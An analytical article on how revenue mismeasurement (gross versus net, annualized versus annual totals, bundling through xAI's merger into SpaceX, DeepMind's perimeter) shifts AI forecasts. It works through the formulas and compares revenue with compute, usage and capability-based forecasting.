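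Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted $17 billion. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she misread the question this way, and that $17 billion was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. But she doubts the misreading caused her error, because she had multiplied the survey's annualized starting figure by her expected growth rate.

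Small groups on the forecasting website Metaculus also forecast too low. In early 2025, seven people answering Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) gave a median forecast of $15.7 billion, and nine people answering a 2025 copy of the question gave a median of $18.2 billion. The outcome was above the upper quartile in both groups.

The survey question left out Google and Microsoft, which made it easier to settle but less useful as a measure of the industry. If Microsoft's AI revenue grew steadily during 2025, its run rate was about $30 billion by the end of the year, as much as the three named companies had together. Around 70% of that probably came from OpenAI, so adding all of it to the total would have counted some customers' money twice. The other $9 billion would have raised the total by about 30%. There was no comparable figure for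 Google, and Epoch AI's earlier method for estimating Gemini's sales allowed for a fivefold error in either direction.

Leaving out a constant share of the industry's revenue wouldn't affect the growth rate. But Google Cloud's revenue from generative AI products grew almost ninefold in the year to early 2026, so the three-company total probably understated how fast the industry was growing.

### Questions about xAI and DeepMind

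A forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will accept afterwards, and bundling can make this difficult even when the question names the companies. This happened in the 2025 survey when xAI bought X. In *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the organisers noted that the purchase would add revenue unrelated to AI and said they would estimate xAI's AI-related revenue. Grok's 2025 revenue was between roughly $170 million and $1.2 billion, so the choice of estimate could change the $30.4 billion total by only about 3%.

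The choice matters much more for the December 2026 forecast, because xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI segment also earns money by renting out computers. Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies is $110 billion, with a 60% chance of a result between $60 billion and $300 billion. The table adds each of three possible figures for xAI to the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August.

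| What counts as xAI's revenue | Annualized amount | Three-company total |
|---|---|---|
| Grok only, by the narrow 2025 estimate | $0.2bn | $105bn |
| X and Grok, second quarter of 2026 | $3.8bn | $109bn |
| SpaceX's whole AI segment, third quarter of 2026 | $30.4bn | $135bn |

Only the last total exceeds Cotra's median. It also counts some money twice, because about half of the segment's revenue is rent from Anthropic. Cursor, which SpaceX agreed to buy, creates another overlap because it has paid Anthropic for models. Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic since August will probably put the December total above $110 billion under any of these rules, but a forecast closer to the actual total could be right or wrong depending on the rule.

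Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) is a question about revenue in 2027. One version showed a probability of 82.5%, but only two people had answered it. Another version has shown 55%.

The wording doesn't specify what counts as DeepMind's revenue. It could mean the British subsidiary's £1.3 billion of internal fees, or the $9–35 billion a year that Google Cloud's generative AI products were earning in early 2026. If DeepMind got credit for every product that uses Gemini, including Search, its revenue would already be far above $100 billion.

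The ambiguity probably won't affect the answer, because only one company needs to reach $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If it grows by about 55% a year from there, its revenue for 2027 will reach $100 billion. DeepMind's revenue would decide the question only if both Anthropic and OpenAI fell short. Whether revenue is counted gross or net could also matter in a close case, since $100 billion of gross revenue at Anthropic might be about $92 billion net.

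### How far an error moves a forecast

The effect of a constant error on a forecast date is easy to calculate. Suppose revenue is R today and grows by a factor of g each year. It reaches a level L after t years, where

t = ln(L/R) / ln(g)

and ln is the natural logarithm. If the published figure is k times the true one, a forecaster will start from kR instead of R and calculate

ln(L/(kR)) / ln(g) = t − ln(k)/ln(g).

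The forecast date is therefore too early by ln(k)/ln(g) years if k is above 1, and too late if k is below 1. The error does not depend on L or R, so it is the same whether the target is one year away or ten.

Suppose a company records $30 billion in revenue when the right figure is $22 billion, which is the correction OpenAI reportedly proposed for Anthropic. Then k is 1.36, and if revenue triples every year, the forecast is 0.28 years (3.4 months) too early. The table compares this with the smaller correction that Anthropic's actual cloud fees imply, and with leaving out half of all revenue.

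| Error | Revenue grows 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross instead of net, with fees of 7.7% | 2.4 months early | 0.9 months early | 0.4 months early |
| $30bn instead of $22bn | 9.2 months early | 3.4 months early | 1.6 months early |
| Half of all revenue left out | 20.5 months late | 7.6 months late | 3.6 months late |

The last row is realistic. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so OpenAI and Anthropic account for only a little over half of it. But 7.6 months is small compared with the other uncertainties in a long-range AI forecast. The same revenue errors will matter more if growth slows, because revenue will then take longer to make up the difference.

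Forecasts of when one company will overtake another are more sensitive to revenue errors. If one company's revenue is misstated by a factor of k, the forecast date shifts by ln(k)/(ln(g₁) − ln(g₂)) years, where g₁ and g₂ are the factors by which the two companies' revenues grow each year, so the shift is larger when the growth rates are closer. With Epoch AI's rates of 10 for Anthropic and 3.4 for OpenAI, increasing OpenAI's revenue by 32%, the largest estimate of the effect of gross recognition, delays the date when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI by 3.1 months.

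A perimeter that widens during the year distorts forecasts more than a constant error does, because it inflates the growth rate as well as the starting level. Suppose a company correctly reports $22 billion, then triples its true revenue to $66 billion while also adding products that don't belong in the total. If those products inflate the new figure by the same factor of 1.36, the company reports $90 billion, and its revenue appears to have grown 4.1 times instead of 3. A forecaster who extrapolates from this will expect revenue to reach ten times its true current level about 8 months too early, and a hundred times about 14 months too early. With a constant error, both forecasts would be 3.4 months too early.

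Using several years of data reduces the distortion. If the definition widened once in three years, average growth would appear to be 3.3 times instead of 4.1. Restating the earlier years under the new definition is better still, because it makes the error constant across years again.

Mixing annual revenue with run rates creates a similar distortion. Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* (2025) describes a database that includes and labels both. Its example assigns the date December 31 to OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million. If revenue triples steadily over a year, the year's total is 61% of the year-end run rate. Treating that total as the year-end run rate would make a forecast about 5.5 months late. Dating annual totals to the middle of the year mostly avoids this error.

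### Revenue and its alternatives

The main objection to revenue as a measure of AI progress is that it also depends on prices, adoption and subsidies. If a lab cuts its price per token by 90% and customers use 30 times as many tokens, revenue triples, just as it would if usage tripled at the same price. Adoption can raise revenue for years after a model stops improving. If progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would "almost certainly continue to grow for a while" (You and Bye). Subsidies can raise or lower revenue. Cursor was selling its service for less than it cost to supply, so some of its sales depended on investors' money, as did some of the model developers' sales to Cursor. A free assistant has the opposite effect, because its use adds no direct AI revenue.

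This objection is strong against using revenue to infer what models can do, but much weaker against using it to predict how much computing power a lab can afford, because a dollar from a late adopter buys as many chips as one from a customer who wanted the newest model. Subsidies are still a problem for that prediction if they are likely to end.

Computing capacity avoids some of these difficulties, since a company can't get more chips by changing a definition. But capacity is an input and doesn't show whether customers want the result. SpaceX, for example, built so much that it rented some to a competitor. Forecasts based on computing power have a mixed record, although the AI Futures Project calls it surprisingly good. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. Computing power and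 algorithms have both improved faster than some later models of this kind assumed.

Usage figures, such as active users or tokens processed, aren't directly affected by how a firm divides a bundle's price. But a user count counts someone who asks one free question a month the same as a programmer who runs an agent all day. Token counts depend on how many words a model uses to do a job, which can change without the job becoming more valuable.

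Capability tests measure what forecasters usually care about most. They also come closer to a controlled comparison, because different models can attempt the same tasks. But extrapolating them requires guessing what score would be enough. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that an AI can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, one assumption about whether growth in this task length was speeding up could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a 21-year shift that is far larger than any of the revenue errors in the table above.

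Forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers are less sensitive to the choice of endpoint. One AI Futures Project forecaster estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast now, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain takes about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. Changing the endpoint to 32-fold, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months. The weakest part of the forecast is its estimate of the current speed-up. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of four times, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

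Labs could make revenue more useful to forecasters by publishing it for each model, along with prices and token counts. If a model and its price stayed the same, growth in its sales would mostly reflect adoption. A jump in sales when a better model replaced it at the same price would be stronger evidence that buyers were paying for new abilities.
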